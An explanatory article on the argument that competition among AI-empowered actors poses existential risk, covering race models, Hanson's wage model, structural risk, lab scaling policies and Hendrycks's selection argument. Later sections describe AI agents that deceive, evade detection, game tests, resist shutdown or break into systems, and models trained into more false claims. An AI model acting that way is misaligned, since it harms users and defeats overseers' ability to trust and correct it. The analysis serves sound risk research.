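# The multi-agent dynamics argument: competition among AI-empowered actors as an existential risk

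## Katja Grace's argument and the steps it leaves out

The multi-agent dynamics argument is that AI poses an existential risk because competition sometimes drives competitors into outcomes that none of them wants, and AI will intensify the competitions that matter. An existential risk here is a risk of human extinction or of a drastic and lasting loss of human influence over the future. The competitors, called "AI-empowered actors", may be companies, states or other groups that use advanced AI, or AI agents that compete themselves. Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, published the argument in August 2024 as one of ten entries in the *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI.

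The entry has two premises. The first is that competition can produce outcomes "undesirable to all parties" in two ways. Selection pressure can spread whatever behaviour survives well, or the stakes can be so high that a well-meaning actor's best strategy endangers everyone, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. The second is that "AI will increase the intensity of relevant competitions." The entry does not state a conclusion. A photograph beside it shows rabbits in Australia, which bred until the government intervened, an outcome that benefited none of the rabbits.

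Grace and the other contributors warn that the ten entries often do not describe independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence. Some describe the same catastrophe using different concepts, so their probabilities should not be added together.

The wording of this argument changed over the summer of 2024. AI Impacts had an overview page online by September 2023, titled *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* In Grace's version of 15 July 2024, the summary of the argument included only selection pressure, and the wording was that AI "may" intensify competition. A month later, "may" had become "will", and the first premise also included high-stakes situations. The July page had already mentioned the nuclear case in passing, under accidents and misuse. Adding high-stakes situations to the premise matters because they and selection pressure work differently and call for different remedies.

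### Pesticides and arsenals

*Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, the AI Impacts page on the argument, uses pesticides as an example of selection. A company could use a less dangerous pesticide, but this would cost more and lose it business, and customers would turn to a seller who uses the cheaper one. Grace last edited the page on 9 August 2024. It still carries a notice that it is incomplete, and another of its examples breaks off mid-sentence.

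This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Nuclear rivalry can be an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but defects if it doubts that the other will hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for a two-player version of each game.

| Game | Both hold back | Both defect | Defect alone | Hold back alone |
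|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides (prisoner's dilemma) | 3 each | 2 each | 4 | 1 |
| Arms (assurance game) | 4 each | 2 each | 3 | 0 |

For each of the pesticide sellers, switching to the cheap product raises the payoff from 3 to 4 if the rival uses the safe one, and from 1 to 2 if the rival uses the cheap one. So both switch, and each ends up with 2 when they could have had 3.

With many sellers, the same result follows even if nobody reasons this way. Suppose a share x of sellers use the safe pesticide, and each seller competes with a rival drawn at random. A safe seller earns 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x on average, and a cheap seller earns 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x. The cheap seller is ahead by 1 whatever x is. If profits pay for expansion, the share of safe sellers therefore shrinks, and the average payoff falls from 3 towards 2. A seller who refuses on principle to use the cheap pesticide only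 changes who does the selling. Theorists call this a multipolar trap, a situation in which each of many competitors must give up something they all value or lose to those who do. A fine of more than 1 on the cheap pesticide would end the trap, but promises would not, because each seller still gains by breaking them.

In the arms case, a state's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p exceeds two-thirds, so a state that is 60 per cent sure of its rival's restraint will arm. If the rival is no surer, both arm and both get 2, although each would have preferred that neither did. Here good evidence of the other side's restraint can be enough to prevent arming, since a state that trusts its rival gains nothing by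 cheating.

The list does not define "intensity", and the word has to mean something different in each game. Under selection, it is roughly how quickly a company loses out in the market by keeping a costly scruple. Grace's page gives the example of shoppers who pay little attention to exact prices, which leaves companies some room to treat their workers well. AI tools that compare products much better would remove that room, for quite small gains to the shopper. In the arms game, intensity more naturally means how much is at stake. If the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −6, the confidence a state needs before it will hold back rises from two-thirds to eight-ninths.

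Behaviour alone does not reveal which game people are playing, or whether they have understood it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, presses the point against those who describe AI development as an arms race. Many people are building AI fast, but it does not follow that building fast serves even their selfish interests, any more than a city should haul in a wooden horse because its enemies are hauling in theirs. Some apparent traps may then be mistakes, which better information could correct without any treaty. (Formal models of such races belong to the next section.)

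### The full argument

Both premises could be true and the danger still small. If AI sharpened a price war between supermarkets, the supermarkets might all regret it, and nobody's survival would be at stake. Grace's page does state the conclusion that the list omits, namely that advanced AI worsens such situations "and through this poses an existential risk to humanity". It also cautions that its own examples are not necessarily on a scale to threaten humanity. Two further steps have to stand between the premises and that conclusion:

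1. Competition can produce outcomes that all parties dislike, through selection pressure or through high stakes.
2. AI will make the relevant competitions more intense.
3. Some of the outcomes that AI worsens in this way can reach existential scale.
4. Neither coordination among the actors nor AI's own helpful effects will offset the worsening.
5. Therefore AI poses an existential risk through competition.

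The third step is easy to picture for high-stakes rivalry, because the weapons themselves can cause harm on the required scale. It takes more explaining for selection, where competition must erode something that human survival or influence depends on, and must keep eroding it past the point where the competitors could still stop. Most ordinary markets have some limit on this kind of harm. For example, a seller whose pesticide kills its customers soon has no one to sell to. Scott Alexander's essay on "Moloch" raises the question of whether AI removes such limits, which a later section discusses along with the wiki's own doubts about scale and direction.

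The fourth step also affects the two games differently. A reader's comment under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the version of the list posted for discussion, proposes AI inspectors with an open design that would report only treaty violations, so a state could admit them without exposing its military secrets. If they worked, they would raise p directly. They would help the pesticide sellers less, because the sellers' problem is not a lack of trust, though they would make a fine easier to enforce. The list's entry is cautious and therefore establishes less, but some writers assert the missing steps outright. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, for example, includes the claim that poor coordination between deployed AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with roughly the full range of human abilities) is a major source of existential risk.

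In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which reports informal polls of about 570 Americans, Grace counts multi-agent dynamics among the arguments that she and Young considered worst. It also did roughly worst at raising respondents' estimates of the risk. The polls are poor evidence about the argument's merits, since respondents found a dummy argument about AI and music more compelling than most of the real ones. Grace and Young's low opinion is better evidence, because they wrote the argument down.

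### Obedient systems and well-meaning owners

The best-known argument on the list concerns bad goals. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* claims that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue goals whose achievement any human would consider devastating, and will be competent enough to achieve them. One of its premises is that humans will not work out how to give such systems goals compatible with human welfare, so the argument would fail if engineers solved that problem.

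The multi-agent argument would hold even if every AI system did exactly as it was told and every person giving the instructions meant well. Grace extends the pesticide example to show how competition would push companies to use AI to find pesticides that work better, but also ones whose harms are harder to trace to the company. An obedient system would carry out that search very well. Writers on AI governance class such dangers as structural risk because they come from the incentives surrounding the actors.

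In practice the two arguments overlap. A developer who fears a rival may skip the work that would have revealed a bad goal in the AI system. Dan Hendrycks has argued that selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones. Either kind of catastrophe would fall under both entries on the list, which is one reason for the contributors' warning about independence.

### Hanson's growth model

In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a snapshot of the list dated 13 August, Grace and Young (2024) name only the economist Robin Hanson as having discussed the multi-agent argument favourably, in a 2001 paper. The wiki version that Young edited two days later names nobody.

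The paper is about wages and growth. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard model in which output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson changes the labour term to L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. Computers of either kind cost P, which keeps falling.

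While P is high, nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers do a few jobs and make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise in step with output per person. Eventually P falls far enough for machine workers to pay for themselves. Investors then build them until a worker's wage equals the return on an ordinary computer, which is P multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling. If those two rates are steady, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices, halving every two years in Hanson's example. Wages could fall below what a human needs to survive if a machine costs less than that to run.

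Meanwhile, with what Hanson calls conservative parameters, economic growth jumps from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of machine workers grows even faster, so average consumption across human and machine minds keeps falling. Hanson calls this "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who held that population growth would cancel out economic gains until people lived at subsistence. This is probably also why the paper appears beside the rabbits.

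Hanson checks the result against a version in which computers take over one type of job after another. Human wages can then rise for a long time before they fall, because each automated job makes the remaining ones more valuable. But wages may keep rising with output if people go on paying for services that only humans can provide, perhaps for the status of having a human servant.

Later work supports the long-run mechanism more than any prediction of an early collapse. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce that work, and labour's share of national income goes to zero. Restrepo also suggests, according to Fortune (2026), that nobody may ever automate much of today's work, because growth does not depend on it. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below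 subsistence level*, takes Hanson's outcome seriously but grants that two centuries of automation have raised average wages. For the nearer term, Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation should still raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they examine. Even in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the effects are mixed. By 2030, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages elsewhere grow faster than they otherwise would.

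### From low wages to catastrophe

Even if Hanson is right about wages, the outcome does not fit the first premise, which concerns results that all parties dislike, because anyone who owns a good share of the capital becomes much richer. Grace's page quotes Hanson's sentence that "machine intelligence has Malthusian implications for population and wages". The next sentence in his paper adds that income per human may still rise rapidly if humans keep a constant fraction of the capital. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use this point to argue that wages may collapse while most people become vastly better off through other income. They write for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, but the reasoning is already in Hanson's paper.

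The danger therefore depends on who owns AI and the assets it needs. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson describes a sudden transition in which almost everyone who owns none of these assets loses the ability to earn a living wage. Without enough charity, "most humans might starve." Hanson's remedy is insurance that pays out from a global portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. The growth model does not cover whether people would buy this insurance, or whether courts would enforce the claims of people with no remaining economic leverage.

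Robin Hanson has not concluded that this competition is an existential risk. In 2009, a reply on Econlib to an earlier subsistence forecast noted that he would deny being a doom-sayer. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he was not persuaded by the arguments for putting a lot of effort into AI risk at that time.

Hanson's economics also suggests a slower route to existential risk, in which humans lose influence. His 2001 model assumes that humans may keep a constant share of capital but includes nothing to protect that share. In the Quillette essay, he says the share might shrink without violence because AIs may be more patient than humans and so save more, may be more productive, and may take a cut when they manage assets their owners cannot follow. Humans could then live comfortably but no longer be "at the center of running our civilization". This would be an existential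 catastrophe under the list's definition, which includes a drastic limit on human influence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable future development. A flourishing civilization run by machines might not qualify under that definition. Hanson observes that many critics would find the outcome unacceptable even if the AIs had earned their position fairly, but he does not make that objection himself.

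## Structural risk, and why careful actors may still race

In Hanson's scenario, humans could lose control of civilization without anyone misusing an AI system or any system malfunctioning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that debates on AI policy did not account well for such cases. Analysts sorted the dangers into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and therefore on the user or engineer who took it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed that analysts also consider structural risk, which comes from the incentives and environment in which people make decisions.

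Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk is to imagine one actor behaving differently. If the danger would largely disappear when a malicious user relented, misuse describes it well enough. If the danger would stay at about the same level despite one actor's change in behavior, it is structural. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

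AI can change incentives in a similar way. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing its weapons to a first strike, and it would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis even if its aims were purely defensive. This could happen even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is.

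Incentives can also affect how safely AI is built. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, contrary to early commentary that blamed its vision system. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

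The Uber case passes the one-actor test only loosely. If those engineers had left the automatic braking on, the victim would probably have lived, but other companies would still have been under pressure to make the same trade-off. The test therefore fits the general risk of such crashes better than it fits this crash.

### Harms without competition

Katja Grace's argument makes a claim about competition that could be false, whereas structural risk is a way of looking at causes and includes harms that do not come from competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include monopoly, which AI might encourage by favouring big companies, and the loss of privacy as data becomes easier to collect and sell. Evidence that AI creates structural risks is therefore not by itself evidence for Grace's premises.

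The boundaries of structural risk are also unclear. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, describes it as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger. The post classed the Uber crash as partly an accident, and a commenter objected that the engineers had knowingly put appearances ahead of safety. One of the two writers conceded more than the commenter had asked for, replying that the concept now "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". The writer thought it was enough to remember that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a mixture.

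Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, has since tried to organize the idea of structural risk by separating structural causes, causes in AI systems themselves, and feedback loops between the two. Grace's argument depends only on the narrower claim that incentives can push careful people into a disaster, so it doesn't require a settled definition of structural risk. A simple model is enough to examine that claim.

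### A race between two careful teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

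A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can overtake by choosing a level just below s − d. It would then have a chance of about s − d of a safe victory. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the trailing team can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as

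s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the other team a reason to overtake it, so it chooses s = d/e, or full safety if d/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With enmity of 0.2 the chance is 50 per cent, and with enmity of 0.1 or less it is zero. In the 80 per cent case, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the trailing team's is 0.1. If both had taken full precautions, the same team would have won, and the leader would have received 1 and the trailing team 0.5. Neither team wanted a disaster, and each did the best it could given what the other was doing.

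The leading team would take full precautions if it knew its rival would too, as in an assurance game. The trailing team would not, because against a fully safe leader it could win with a safety level of almost 0.9, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 it gets by staying behind. Trust alone therefore cannot end this race, and the trailing team has to face some penalty for cutting corners or care less about losing.

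### What rivals know about each other

Grace suggests, on a page for AI Impacts, that AI might sometimes calm arms races by giving each side better information about who is ahead, since racing is worthwhile only if the winner is in some doubt. In the calculation above, the leader always wins but still cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Better information does calm the race if it shows that the lead is large compared with the enmity, because the trailing team then gives up and the leader can be careful. If the teams learn that they are nearly level, they take more risks.

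Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. A higher μ means that skill counts for more in the race and corner-cutting for less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
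|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams have no idea where they stand, because they can't be sure that cutting safety would help them win. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard the task was. Developers who can compare their models on public tests are no longer close to it.

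It is less clear whether teams should know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. Teams that know both capabilities take risks when they are close. As μ rises, the chance that both teams are weak becomes small sooner than the chance that they are close, which is why openness looks better in the first row and worse in the last two.

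The model leaves out luck, since the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. At m = 5, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 62 per cent of the time, and at m = 50 it wins more than 99 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches d/e, the same level as in the earlier model. When m is lower, a given cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by less, so both sides take more care. In their plotted case, where enmity is 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

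They suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the British and American governments were much more certain, and spending on the bomb rose steeply. If AI follows the same path, sharing information about progress could help early in the race but do harm near the end.

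Their other historical cases illustrate the model more than they test it. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of a large missile force they did not have. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the buildup. But the Americans were mostly building more of the same weapon, while the model is about the danger of being first to develop a new one.

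Other models give different results for the effect of a large lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and co-authors, who found that a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The wiki's claim is therefore most reliable for rivals who can tolerate losing, and hard to rely on for bitter rivals in a close race, which is the case that matters most to the argument.

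### If the AI itself wins

In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace objects to the arms-race picture. She points out that a country in an ordinary arms race can hope to get ahead and win, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Rushing could then cause a country to lose, as in her later comparison with the wooden horse.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues already allows for this. An AI takeover counts as a disaster in which every team gets 0, yet the teams still race. Making AI more dangerous for everyone does not stop them either. If even perfect precautions work only half the time, all the payoffs are halved, so the trailing team's choice between overtaking and staying behind is unchanged. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader still chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 80 to 90 per cent.

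Grace is more persuasive when she questions the model's other numbers. She lists several that could change the game, including how much safety a slower pace adds and how bad it is to come second. If each gain in speed meant giving up five times as much safety as in the model, the trailing team would have to give up 0.5 of safety to close a gap of 0.1. That would gain it nothing, so the leader could take full precautions. Enmity may also be lower for the public than for the people making the decisions. As Grace says, it may not matter much to most of us whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune.

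She also lists how others respond. Suppose the leader in the model could publicly bind itself to full safety before its rival chose. The rival would overtake, but it would need to cut its own safety only to just under 0.9, so the chance of disaster would be about 10 per cent instead of 80. Surprisingly, the leader would be better off even though it lost the race, with an expected payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.2.

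This depends on the rival being careless only because of the pressure it is under. If the rival kept its safety level at 0.1 whatever the leader did, the leader's restraint would let the rival win and raise the chance of disaster from 80 to 90 per cent. Grace compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might sprint too and would do it less carefully. Whether this is a good reason depends on what Bob is like, and the sprinter has an obvious motive to think badly of him.

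### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic now makes a version of this argument in its safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. The company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

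The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for, so it changed its promise in anticipation of what rivals might do.

The policy now includes commitments that depend on competitors, and two of them closely match the model. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable "highly capable" model. Anthropic will then delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument.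 It will then at least match their precautions, and delay if it must. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs no more to adopt, though not necessarily to delay for it.

Anthropic loosened a promise about the future. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections, though GovAI's first reaction to the change was "rather negative".

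In 2025, OpenAI allowed for a similar adjustment in its *Preparedness Framework*, which recognizes that another developer might release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards and so limit how far OpenAI could reduce the overall risk. The Decoder reported that OpenAI could then adjust its requirements, provided that the overall risk does not increase. This condition may be weaker than it sounds, because once a rival's release has raised the danger, an OpenAI release with somewhat looser safeguards may add little to it. A third company could then reason the same way about OpenAI's release. Armstrong and colleagues describe a race to the bottom that proceeds through small steps like these.

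Google DeepMind's language is milder. Its framework, as quoted in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, calls the safety of frontier models a global public good and favours measures "adopted by industry as a whole". This calls for joint action but does not by itself permit DeepMind to lower its standards. But Semafor reported that its chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested by February 2026 that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

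Six months later OpenAI did slow down, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company was also keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. New monitoring took up roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it covered.

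This is good evidence that competition does not always override caution, even at a leading company, but it is weaker evidence about existential risk. The break-in happened during testing, in time for OpenAI to change course, and the company had its own reasons to prevent another one. In the race model, the only disaster comes after someone has won, and everyone bears the loss. A company that responds well to survivable accidents may still take too large a risk of a fatal one.

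## Whether natural selection would favour ruthless AI systems

In the race models, people decide how safe to make an AI system. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition may take much of that decision away from them. He expects rivalry between companies and between armed forces to act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals. The systems best at getting themselves copied would spread, and he thinks they would tend to deceive people, gather power and have few scruples.

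Katja Grace's pesticide example involves selection among companies. Hendrycks adds selection among the AI systems that companies and states use. A company whose agent does badly can survive by replacing it with a copy of a rival's. Scruples could therefore disappear from the AI systems in a market even if the same companies stayed in business. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) also includes selection pressures among its seven risk factors.

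In Hendrycks's example, one company tells its agent "don't break the law", and a less responsible company tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may obey the law almost all the time. But it has all of the first agent's options, plus the option of breaking the law when that would be profitable and go unnoticed. Hendrycks concludes that it will generally do better. The example leaves out the value of being trusted. Customers might pay more for an agent that provably cannot cheat them, and then the extra option would be a handicap.

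### Three conditions and a tendency

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks calls these variation, retention and differential fitness, and argues that AI systems will meet all three. Systems will vary because armies, retailers and people who want an assistant will adapt AI to different ends. Later systems will resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing systems or, when they train a model from scratch, reuse earlier designs and data. Customers will adopt cheaper and more accurate systems faster. Other traits could also help a system spread, such as seeming more useful than it is, or being so entangled in a company's operations that people are afraid to turn it off.

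These conditions are easy to satisfy. Hendrycks thinks musical genres and car designs meet them too, so meeting them is not enough to make something dangerous. The argument depends more on his next premise, that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. A male lion that kills its rivals' cubs fathers more of its own, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last. Hendrycks calls an AI system's behaviour selfish if it spreads the system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. This broad definition can include a system that does a job well enough to replace a worker, even if its owner wanted exactly that. A world full of selfish systems in this sense need not be a catastrophe, so the argument also depends on the stronger claim that the traits that spread will include deception and the pursuit of power.

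Selection has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might cooperate with people for the same reasons. Animals return favours, but people may have little to offer a system far more capable than they are. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems would have much more in common with each other than with people. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members. He also does not want to rely on intelligent systems discovering morality, since they would have to discover a morality that is good for humans and then act on it.

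Safety measures could counter selection for ruthlessness, but they have limits. Training meant to reward good behaviour may reward only passing the test. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests. Checking whether a system is honest about its beliefs would not expose one that wrongly believed its plans were harmless. If one developer removed every selfish trait from its system, that system might lose ground to those of less careful developers. Hendrycks still recommends using many such measures together, along with regulation and international cooperation to reduce the competition itself. He regards natural selection among AI systems as assured, which "leaves only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity".

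### Which way selection pushes

Intensity is not the only open question. The economist Tyler Cowen has complained that the argument lacks a model, and even a very simple one shows that selection could push the other way. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its simple form it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is fitness (the number of copies an individual leaves), and w̄ is average fitness. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.

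Suppose half of all agents are strict about the law (z = 0) and half are lax (z = 1). In each round, companies make 1.0 copies of each strict agent and 1.1 of each lax one. The covariance between z and fitness is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, and average fitness is 1.05. The lax share rises by 0.025/1.05, or 2.4 percentage points, to 52.4 per cent. The ratio of lax to strict agents grows by a factor of 1.1 every round, so after 25 rounds it is about 10.8 to 1, and the lax share is about 92 per cent.

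If buyers or regulators instead penalise lax agents, so that companies make only 0.9 copies of each, the covariance becomes −0.025. The lax share falls to 47.4 per cent after one round and about 7 per cent after 25, although selection is about as strong as before. If people withdraw any agent they catch breaking the law, they need to catch only a little over 9 per cent of lax agents per round to reverse the original trend. The dispute about Hendrycks's argument is largely about whether this covariance is positive or negative.

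The simple form of the equation assumes exact copies. The full equation adds a term for changes that arise in copying, which for AI would include any changes developers deliberately make between versions. Those changes could work against selection or add to it.

### Dogs, airliners and reactors

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". One is the minimal definition given by Lewontin's conditions, which both dog breeding and life in the wild meet. The other is blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces, and the prediction of selfishness depends on this second meaning. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI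 systems still meet that definition, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix. He sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, because companies under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human choice is enough, but it doesn't settle what competition rewards. Boudry and Friederich point to the record of other risky technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

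Hendrycks also cites aviation, as an argument for regulation. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years, under a regulator that must approve new aircraft before they enter service. But he adds that aviation's rules are "written in blood", and he wants AI to have rules before accidents happen. The two sides therefore disagree less about aviation than about whether AI will get similar treatment. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, but general AI could fail in many unforeseen ways, and its developers do not understand its inner workings. Still, they point out that breeders shaped animals and crops for centuries without understanding genes, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

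Both sides expect that if AI systems copied themselves without human control and competed for computing power and money, selection would produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral. They also think that very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, but people might have no say in the plan.

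### Selecting for the appearance of safety

Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that human control over AI systems' reproduction does not make the systems safe. An army might select AI systems for lethality, just as some breeders selected dogs for aggression. People can also select only for traits they can observe.

Suppose a market starts with equal numbers of three types of agent. Strict agents, which obey the law, get 1.0 copies each per round. Reckless lawbreakers, which regulators often catch, get 0.9. Discreet lawbreakers, which break the law only when nobody is looking, get 1.05. After 25 rounds, about 76 per cent of agents are discreet lawbreakers. Enforcement would still appear to have worked, because the reckless share has fallen from a third to under 2 per cent.

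Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception cannot explain where the aims came from. They add that Darwinian deception would have to build up over many generations while designers failed to select against it effectively. This is a good reply to the idea that selection must produce scheming AI systems, but selection can favour agents that give a false impression even if they have no hidden aims. If customers cannot check a sales agent's claims, an agent that happens to exaggerate may sell more, and its owner will copy it.

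### Experiments with simulated markets

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested something close to this. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check their messages for misconduct.

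The training worked. After training with the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56 per cent of comparisons, and human judges preferred them at almost the same rate. The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found misconduct, before and after training with the second method. The averages cover both models and both methods.

| Misconduct | Qwen | Llama | Average relative change | Average with a second audience |
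|---|---|---|---|---|
| False product claims | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 | +29% | +18% |
| Populist campaigning | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 | +10% | +19% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | +25% | 0% |
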